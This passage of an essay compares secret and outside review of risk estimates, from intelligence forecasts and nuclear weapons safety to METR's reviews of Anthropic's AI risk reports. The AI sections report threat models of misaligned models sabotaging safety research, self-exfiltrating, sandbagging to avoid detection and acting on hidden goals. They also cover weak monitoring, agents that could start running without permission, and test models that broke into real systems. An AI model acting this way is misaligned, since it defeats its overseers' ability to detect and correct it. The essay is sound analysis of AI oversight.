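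The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, with an average Brier score of 0.074 (lower is better). Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, since events they called likely happened more often than they had said. They were most cautious about the questions that mattered most to policymakers.

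Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains this caution. Analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager, often consulted colleagues, and knew that skeptical officials would read the result. Closed review can therefore discourage overconfidence when the reviewers are demanding. But the study had no open group answering the same questions, so it can't show whether outsiders would have done better.

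Easy questions could also have produced a good score. In one published example, analysts gave a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months, and a cautious newspaper reader might have said the same. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration and underconfidence. It found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

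American evidence is less favorable. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports that Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates. The early judgments were quite overconfident, but later ones were better. Friedman himself surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries, who made 63,130 judgments. Statements they considered 90 percent certain were true only 58 percent of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

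Friedman's officials were about as overconfident as members of the public who took the same survey online. The officials answered alone and without research, whereas managers and colleagues had reviewed the Canadian forecasts. The questions also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but review may have mattered more than a career spent working with secrets.

### Did amateurs beat the analysts by 30 percent?

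From 2011 to 2015, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies funded a forecasting tournament. The most successful entrant, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers without access to classified information. In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than analysts who could read intercepted messages. The claim became a standard argument for open forecasting.

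A 30 percent improvement in a Brier score is smaller than it sounds. A well-calibrated forecaster who always says 80 percent scores 0.16, and one who always says 87 percent scores about 0.11, roughly 30 percent lower.

The main published comparison is a 2015 study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the project with the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market on 139 questions. In that market, cleared analysts bought and sold shares that paid out if an event happened, so the price served as a forecast. The project's best method scored about 35 percent better than the market. Ignatius could not have been describing these results, because the questions ran from August 2013 to May 2014. Much of the information about the cleared market remains classified.

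technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, explain why even the published result does not show that amateurs beat analysts. The winning method took recent forecasts from selected volunteers and gave more weight to those with good records. It then pushed the combined probability toward 0 or 100 percent. The cleared analysts' forecasts got no such treatment. The researchers also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several others did almost as well. None of the methods used only the project's elite "superforecasters", despite what some later papers stated.

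The groups may also have been poorly matched. Analysts chose which questions to trade on, and a commenter on the review noted that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the ruble for fun. The market's results therefore may not show how well the agencies' specialists forecast in their own fields.

The fairest comparison is between two groups using the same method. The Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market, which reportedly did about as well as the cleared one. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the cleared market. When both sides used markets, being closed did no visible harm, but access to secrets gave no visible advantage either, perhaps because newspapers already contained most of what mattered or because the cleared market had too few traders. The 30 percent figure is better evidence that careful aggregation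 improves forecasts than that openness does.

Access to secrets can also mislead people about how much they know. In *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), Travers and colleagues found that people rated foreign-policy information as higher quality when they believed it had been secret.

### Written reports against a market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared intelligence agencies' reports with the cleared market inside those agencies. They posted 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports as questions on the market. The reports used words rather than numbers, so five experienced analysts estimated the probability each forecast seemed to imply. On average, the market's forecasts missed the outcome by 0.302 and the reports' by 0.416. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50 percent would score 0.5.

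The market had the benefit of later news, since its questions opened at least 13 days after each report appeared. But its accuracy advantage over the reports was smaller after longer delays, and it remained when readers adjusted their estimates for current events. The reports also seemed to overestimate how likely events were. Readers thought the reports gave 24 events roughly a 70 percent chance, but only eight of them happened.

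David Mandel objected that the readers might have substituted their own opinions for what the reports implied. In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) calculated that this bias explained only about 12 percent of the variation in the readers' estimates. They also argued that a report should be judged by what its readers understand. The Bay of Pigs assessment supports their argument, since what its author meant by "fair" did not help Kennedy.

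Both methods were closed, so we can learn little about secrecy itself from the result. It suggests, however, that a secret program can improve its forecasts without publishing them. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from a report's conclusion after reading it, and in 32 of those cases the forecast became more accurate. This is a small sample, but it suggests that readers can use a report's evidence to correct its conclusion, which they can't do if they receive only the conclusion.

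### From elections to catastrophes

None of these studies tested the kind of judgment that failed at Bravo or Chernobyl. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that the tournament's questions covered periods from a few weeks to several months. Forecasters could therefore learn from their mistakes, and researchers could score them on many outcomes. In the Canadian study, the two possible results were split about 60 to 40, whereas a catastrophe may have no precedent.

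The Brier score is almost useless for judging forecasts of very rare events. Suppose the true chance of a meltdown is one in 20,000 per reactor per year, as WASH-1400 estimated, and an insider says one in a million. The insider is wrong by a factor of 50, but their expected score is only about two billionths worse than that of a forecaster who gives the true chance. Other scoring rules penalize such errors more heavily, but researchers would still have to wait thousands of reactor-years for enough meltdowns to tell the two forecasters apart.

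A tournament also scores only answers to questions somebody thought to ask. Better calibration might have made Bravo's fallout planners less certain, but it would not have revealed that they had left out most of the cloud.

Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic are closer to catastrophic-risk assessment, and openness did not prevent overconfidence in them. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports an April 2020 survey in which people in Britain gave ranges that they were 75 percent sure would contain figures such as the year's death toll. The true figure fell within 44 percent of the experts' ranges and 12 percent of the laypeople's. The paper also notes that practiced amateurs on the public forecasting site Metaculus appeared to beat infectious-disease modelers on several other questions.

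In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median superforecaster said 1 percent and the median expert 6 percent, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. In 2025 the institute scored the participants' short-term forecasts and found the two groups about equally accurate, so short-term accuracy was no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction.

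## Can cleared outsiders replace open review?

Catastrophes are too rare for a secret program to learn from its forecasting record, so it needs critics who can find mistakes in its reasoning beforehand. The United States has tried to get this criticism without publishing its secrets by having two weapons laboratories check each other, hiring academics with clearances, and appointing panels to examine particular dangers.

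### Rival laboratories

Los Alamos and Livermore both design the nuclear parts of American weapons, and during the Cold War they competed to design new weapons. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), formal peer review was less common in those years because a test explosion could show whether a design worked.

After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, the laboratories began to examine each other's calculations and experiments much more closely. The 2015 report judged these reviews "healthy and robust" but also found gaps. Except for a few major reviews, both design laboratories lacked written rules on when work needed checking, who should check it and what had to be done with the findings. Sandia had such rules but used fewer outside experts than they required.

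Rivalry does not guarantee useful criticism. In the design study for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, teams from both laboratories produced inventive designs, but experts at one laboratory had no chance to criticize the other's design before officials saw both. The committee thought this made the study less valuable, and reported that the way the study was run caused "deep resentments". Reviewers need to exchange objections while the designers can still respond to them.

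The two laboratories may also come to share weaknesses. Both now rely on records of old tests, and the committee expected the last staff with hands-on experience of designing and testing weapons to be gone within about a decade. It urged the laboratories to keep using different methods. Livermore's check of the Bravo finding had that advantage because it used the laboratory's own programs, though possibly some of the same nuclear data.

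### JASON

JASON is a group of academic scientists with top-secret clearances who spend six weeks each summer answering technical questions for government agencies. About twenty physicists founded it in 1960, and by 2011 it had 30 to 40 members. Finkbeiner (2011) explains in *JASON past, present, and future* that the members see classified science as their specialty. Small, isolated groups of government scientists do this work without ordinary peer review, so it can become unrealistic.

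JASON's leaders choose its members, who can stay as long as they like unless the leaders ask them to go. The agencies that pay for its studies propose questions, then work with JASON to make them specific enough to answer. JASON does not advise on policy. Its independence makes it useful to officials who suspect that their own advisers are softening their criticism. For example, the Army wanted an electrically powered gun for its tanks. JASON found that making one small enough would take too many improbable breakthroughs, and the Pentagon canceled the program.

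JASON has lost a sponsor by defending this independence. Around 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that supplied nearly half of JASON's budget, insisted that the group admit three people DARPA had chosen. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor After DARPA Cancels Contract* identifies them as two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused, and DARPA ended the relationship. A more senior Pentagon office then took over the funding.

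Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) reports that the Pentagon let JASON's contract lapse that year and that the agency that runs the weapons laboratories gave the group a short-term one. Congress told the Pentagon to keep using JASON. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*, the Pentagon then requested no money for it, so the House added $3 million. Officials who run a program can't dictate JASON's conclusions, but they can stop funding it. JASON has survived partly because it has several customers.

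A more serious limit is that JASON answers the questions agencies ask. If no agency suspects a danger, none is likely to commission a study of it. JASON's accuracy is also hard to judge, because it does not formally track what happens to its advice and many of its reports are classified.

### The Drell panel

In May 1990, Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that several types of nuclear warhead had had safety problems but that all were now safe. Testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this assurance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). That year the House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, asked three physicists for an independent review.

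Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel. The other members were John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and Charles Townes of Berkeley, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. All three were independent of the weapons program but familiar with it from years of advising the government. The committee's chairman, Les Aspin, let them decide what their review required, and the Energy Department promised full cooperation.

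Congress published the panel's findings in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), with the discussion of individual weapons in a separate classified section. The panel worried that a fire, a crash or a handling accident could scatter plutonium or, much worse, cause a nuclear explosion. No accident with an American weapon had ever caused one, but the weapons program would have to modify or retire most of its weapons to meet modern safety criteria. It had put new weapons ahead of repairs to old ones, and in 1983 it had approved a new submarine missile whose design favored range over some safety features.

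Insiders had already raised many of these concerns:

| Year | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| From 1974 | Repeated concerns about a short-range missile, the SRAM-A, carried by bombers on alert | Many stayed on alert or in the active stockpile until 1990 |
| 1985 | A presidential task group under William Clark found it "distressing" that improvements identified in 1973 had not begun until 1984 | The government created a council to oversee nuclear weapons |
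| 1988 | An Energy Department group under Gordon Moe wrote that "attention to safety has waned" | The council gained a safety committee, and a study of the SRAM-A began |

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A off the alert bombers in June 1990, after the problem became public and about six months before the Drell panel reported. Sixteen years of internal warnings had not led to its removal, which suggests that publicity mattered more than any new discovery by outsiders. But the program could act quickly without prolonged public pressure, and the panel praised how fast the program had modified some nuclear artillery shells.

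People in the program knew about the danger and others chose to live with it, so most of this was not an error of estimation. But more realistic computer simulations in the preceding three years had also exposed a real error, showing that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than anyone had believed. That discovery depended on faster computers, so open review might not have produced it any sooner.

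The panel also challenged how the program argued that its weapons were safe. Since 1968, an official standard had required that a warhead in an accident have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion. Drell and his colleagues wrote that nobody could confirm such a figure for every contingency. They argued that in a dispute, the program should have to prove a weapon safe rather than treat a lack of evidence of danger as reassurance.

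The panel traced part of the problem to the reviewers' careers. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the two existing groups that reviewed its safety, and most of their members usually reported to that service. An active one-star officer chaired the newer safety committee, although some of its members outranked him. The panel proposed "red teams" of people who had not helped to develop the weapon they were examining. If the designers rejected a team's objections, the team could take them as high as the secretaries of defense and energy.

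A few years later the Los Alamos Study Group, an organization critical of the laboratories, said in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, partly by retiring weapons. Many of those weapons would have been retired anyway because the Cold War ended, so it is hard to say how much the panel improved safety.

### Team B

Outside reviewers with excellent access can do worse than the insiders they criticize. In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members came from outside the intelligence agencies, thought official estimates understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. The board members who examined the estimates included Edward Teller and John Foster, who later served on the Drell panel.

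They had good reason to be dissatisfied. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a historical chapter by Raymond Garthoff, describes a run of low forecasts. In 1964 the official estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Analysts counted current missiles accurately but assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough to deter an attack.

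In 1976 the Director of Central Intelligence, George H. W. Bush, let three outside teams study the same data as the government's analysts. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that the two teams on technical subjects made a constructive contribution, with give-and-take. The third team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives. Its members shared an outlook, and the committee concluded that their selection had "predetermined" the result. The agencies also sent fairly junior analysts to debate these well-known critics.

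Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members, arguing that the experiment was meant to discover why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to recruit people who disagreed with them. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected to the committee's refusal to judge which side was right, because the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy.

Later evidence mostly goes against Pipes's team. The team suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had fewer than half that many. Air Force intelligence had stressed the bomber's ability to reach the United States, while the CIA correctly expected the Soviets to use it closer to home. The team also treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as a possible sign that one was already in service. Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia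 article *Team B*, found that virtually all of the team's criticisms had proved wrong. He was not a neutral judge, because he had worked on official estimates, but the bomber numbers support his conclusion.

The team's criticism of the analysts' methods was better supported, although finding flaws in an estimate did not qualify the team to produce a better one. It accused the analysts of explaining Soviet decisions in American terms, and Garthoff agrees that this habit contributed to some of the low forecasts. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults the team identified persist, including the habit of studying each weapons program in isolation.

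Some of the team's defenders also wanted a different kind of estimate, one that assumed the worst case. The Los Angeles Times (1993) quoted Caspar Weinberger, defense secretary for most of the 1980s, as saying, "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business." A worst-case forecast of Bravo's fallout would have cost some money and caused some delay, but it would have protected the islanders. A worst-case estimate of an enemy, however, can lead a government to build weapons that alarm that enemy, which may create a new danger.

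### Conditions for useful closed review

The four arrangements differed in ways that help to explain their results.

| | Rival laboratory | JASON | Drell panel | Team B on Soviet objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers | The weapons program | JASON itself | Congress | Critics of the official estimates, with the CIA |
| Access | Extensive | What each study requires | Extensive | The same data as official analysts |
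| Who set the questions | Mostly the program | The paying agency, with JASON | Congress, with wide freedom for the panel | The advisory board, with the CIA |
| Who could act | Laboratory and program managers | The paying agency | Congress and two cabinet secretaries | The Director of Central Intelligence |
| What the public learned | Little | Contents of unclassified reports | Most of the findings | Garbled leaks at first |

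The choice of members matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Pipes's team had access, freedom and the attention of senior officials, but these didn't make up for its one-sided membership. A program that picks its own reviewers has the opposite problem, because it can avoid anyone likely to embarrass it. JASON solves this by choosing its own members, though they may recruit people like themselves. It had only physicists at first and added other scientists in the 1970s after some acrimony. A deliberately skeptical team can still be useful if an equally strong team answers it and someone neutral hears both, much as Ord and his colleagues proposed.

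Reviewers also need access to the place or data where the problem lies, and freedom to look beyond the question they were given. Emilio Segrè discovered the danger at Oak Ridge only because he insisted on visiting the plant. A reviewer who saw only the plant's measurements would probably have missed it.

Cleared outsiders' findings must reach someone with the power and a reason to act. The Moe group reported to the Energy Department, where the senior post for nuclear weapons had no permanent holder for more than three years. Congress was a better recipient because it controlled the money and did not operate the weapons.

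A public summary makes a warning harder to ignore and protects the reviewers from misrepresentation. The conclusions of Pipes's team leaked anyway, in what the Senate committee called a garbled and one-sided form. The Drell panel showed that reviewers can publish their reasoning and recommendations while keeping sensitive details secret. It is reasonable to judge the outside assessors whom some AI companies now admit by whether they can do the same.

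When a danger is already known, especially a technical one, a panel that meets all these conditions can do much of what open review does. It is a weaker substitute when nobody has thought of the danger yet. Three reviewers can easily miss a flaw that a large readership would catch, especially if all three are physicists. The Drell panel did not need to find much that was new, because insiders had already warned of the problems.

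### Guarding fewer secrets

Another approach is to classify less, so that people without clearances can check more of the work. In 1995 the Energy Department asked a group under Albert Narath to review everything it classified. The group's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) describes a popular suggestion from the public to put "high fences" around the most sensitive subjects and release much of the rest. The group recommended that officials classify information only if they can explain an identifiable risk to national security.

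Narath's group also considered what secrecy can protect. A government can keep a military plan secret for as long as nobody leaks or steals it, because an enemy cannot work it out by experiment. But competent scientists elsewhere can eventually discover a fact of nature. Methods for making something fall between the two, since others may find a different way to achieve the same result. On this reasoning, the case for secrecy is often weakest for basic science, which outside reviewers are well placed to check.

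The information that deserves protection also changes over time. The National Academies noted in 1995 that old, simple bomb designs had become more dangerous to release after the Cold War, because the main worry was now countries without nuclear weapons. The size of the American stockpile had become less sensitive. The case for releasing health and environmental data is even stronger. In 1993 the Energy Department revealed that it had kept a fifth of all American nuclear tests secret, including some that released radiation. Until then, outsiders estimating the harm from testing had worked from an incomplete list.

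Keeping fewer secrets but guarding them more strictly would have helped Lester Van Middlesworth and other fallout researchers more than it would have helped a critic of Bravo's predicted yield, which depended on the bomb's design. Even with fallout, it is hard to decide what to keep secret, because the composition of Bravo's ash revealed something about the weapon. Narath's group took comments from the public but chose its working group members from people with clearances, because nobody else could see the secrets they were considering for release.

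## What has outside review found in AI companies' risk assessments?

Since 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has combined private review with published findings, much as the Drell panel did. It argues in risk reports how much catastrophic risk its models pose, and it shows an outside evaluator more of the evidence than it shows the public. The evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR has published its opinion of several of these reports, so its reviews are some of the most direct evidence of how well an AI company assesses risk in private.

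### The 2025 pilot report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It was concerned that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

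METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage was low but found some of Anthropic's reasoning overconfident. METR had read the full report and a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and had questioned key employees. For example, Anthropic had argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because people would then give it fewer opportunities to do harm. METR replied that such a model might do so to avoid detection while waiting for a better opportunity. METR also thought Opus 4 could in theory act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing out any reasoning that would reveal them, though it considered this unlikely.

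METR's review led Anthropic to fix some problems in its report before publishing it. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because of those fixes.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions, the passages it had removed before publication. Anthropic (2025) said it removed text that could help people misuse AI, and commercially sensitive text that would not benefit the public enough to justify publishing it. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were good, whether it had weighed them fairly against the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, Anthropic had marked each one in place, and METR thought they were justified on balance. The only redacted details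 that mattered to METR's assessment were how the models differed in scale and training, and Anthropic added a general description of these differences at METR's request.

Even so, one important part of the evidence stayed private. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on, and could publish the questions but not Anthropic's answers.

### Weak arguments and wrong conclusions

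METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

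METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but not whether AI might speed research up substantially before then. Bravo's fallout forecast had also left out a process, but in this case a reviewer caught the omission. Six months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's own progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, although AI still could not do the most important research by itself.

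If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. But this evidence emerged after the model's release, so it could not have informed that decision. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR wrote a second review covering the expected changes but advised readers to rely on its first review.

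The section on automated research also shows why counting redactions can mislead. METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions in that section, yet the argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of how well models do AI research. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence. Readers can easily miss that evidence is unpublished when a company summarizes it in a sentence instead of marking a redaction.

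In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that estimate in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because Anthropic's models had limited abilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

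Both reviews found that Anthropic had not given good enough reasons for its conclusion, though neither showed that the conclusion was wrong. This is still a serious fault because, as the formula from Ord and colleagues implies, the chance that an argument is unsound can matter more than the probability it produces. METR could therefore agree that the risk was probably low and still object to the argument.

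The reason for a correct conclusion also affects how long it stays correct. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do much harm, the next model may not be safe. An assessor who cannot detect an increase in risk could keep rating it "low" when it no longer is.

### The August report in public and in private

The same August report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI had made this work significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be. METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the wording of the two:

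| Version | What Anthropic wrote about the speedup |
|---|---|
| Public | Research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private | The central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out its uncertainty. Someone who read only that sentence would have thought the company had ruled out a doubling, which it privately considered plausible. The range became too narrow in the writing of the public version, not in the analysis. The public version of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq had a similar fault.

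METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought the report had understated the acceleration, and that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

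METR published a larger study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence was a score that combines the results of many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analyzing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

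Anthropic's public sentence in August may have been true despite the November estimate, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI's help, whereas METR compared the company's recent progress with its earlier progress. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, the pace without that help would have been 1.2, so AI was multiplying it by about 1.7. On that rough calculation, "not yet by a factor of 2" could have been true even in October. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic published a firmer statement than it believed.

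Outsiders soon disagreed with the company's caution. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not part of the team, as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

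### What the redactions removed

For the November study, Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing material mattered. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

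According to Bot Mutiny, METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These omissions mattered most for predicting what would happen next. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Other researchers can therefore examine the public test scores, which are the weaker part of the case, but not the evidence for one of METR's most alarming findings.

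Anthropic's reason has some merit, because if rapid progress is itself dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger. But the secrecy also protects the company's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions serve which purpose. The ash from the Bravo nuclear test posed a similar dilemma.

Brinsa reports that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. In 2025, by contrast, METR had reviewed each redaction and called the balance reasonable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

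METR added that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. More readers would have been especially useful here, because some readers in Stastny and Lehner's study used a report's evidence to improve on its conclusion.

In September, writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She accepted that other scientists would have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thought they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence would let other companies copy safety methods that work, and it would bring in scientists who gain less from fast progress. It would also let the public tell rigorous evaluators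 from friendly ones, which matters when a company chooses its own reviewers. The November study did not meet that standard because of Anthropic's redactions.

### Who controls the published review

METR has worked under several different agreements, and some gave the company considerable power over what METR published.

| METR's work | The company's rights over the text |
|---|---|
| Summary of tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final wording |
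| Review of misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part |
| Study of four companies, published in May 2026 | Each company could redact its own non-public information or leave the study, but could not veto the public report |
| Study of AI-accelerated research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

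Anthropic did not use its veto in October. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions to their review and that they changed no conclusions during the publication process. But a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften a criticism in the first draft, and a record of redactions would not show that.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly do so on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop.

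METR also explained that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this had affected the study. It allowed any company to withdraw without public notice until that company had approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It listed these omissions among the effects of its relationships with the companies, although most editors would cut such claims anyway.

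Reviewers can depend on a company in this way without being paid. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November study, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. But METR needs access from the companies, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's admission that it could lose some of that access by criticizing redactions. One member of the team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. JASON survived its break with DARPA because it had other sponsors.

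### The transcripts that a search missed

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and reported three incidents. The models' instructions had described the test environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Greg Casar asked which models, dates and types of test the search of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been no other incidents. These were the right questions, because even a search that large can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant runs or can't detect an intrusion in the runs it covers.

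The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found only while preparing files for METR. By 9 September the company had disclosed four incidents. Bravo's planners had similarly relied too heavily on incomplete fallout surveys from the Mike test.

The discovery is good but unusual evidence for outside review. Preparing records for someone outside the company led staff to material their own search had missed. METR did not need superior expertise, or even to read the files, for this to happen. An internal audit could have had the same effect if the auditors had asked for the complete records instead of the results of the earlier search.

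### Working inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR much closer access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. This is an embedded assessment, in which outside reviewers have much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its employees. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

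Embedded reviewers have one main advantage: they can come across evidence nobody thought to send them, as Emilio Segrè did at Oak Ridge. In METR's earlier misalignment review, by contrast, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. With closer access, METR has already found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI used to monitor their own AI agents.

The November study shows how much control a company can keep over an outside review. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic provided more than METR had expected, including test scores for unreleased models, though the team neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing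 power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so outsiders do not know what the check would have found.

Most of that study took place before the new arrangement began, so later ones may go deeper. But Anthropic can still require redactions, and six people cannot examine everything in a large company. They may also share some of the company's assumptions, because evaluators and AI developers recruit from the same small field. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Another team could repeat a test if METR published it in enough detail, but not an interview with an employee or a judgment about a redacted chart.

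Sharing secrets with evaluators also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models, and that in May they had tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, and it increased its spending on security. A company can reasonably ask its evaluators for strong protection, but the risk justifies careful handling more than it justifies refusing access.

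### Why the best-documented company may not be the worst

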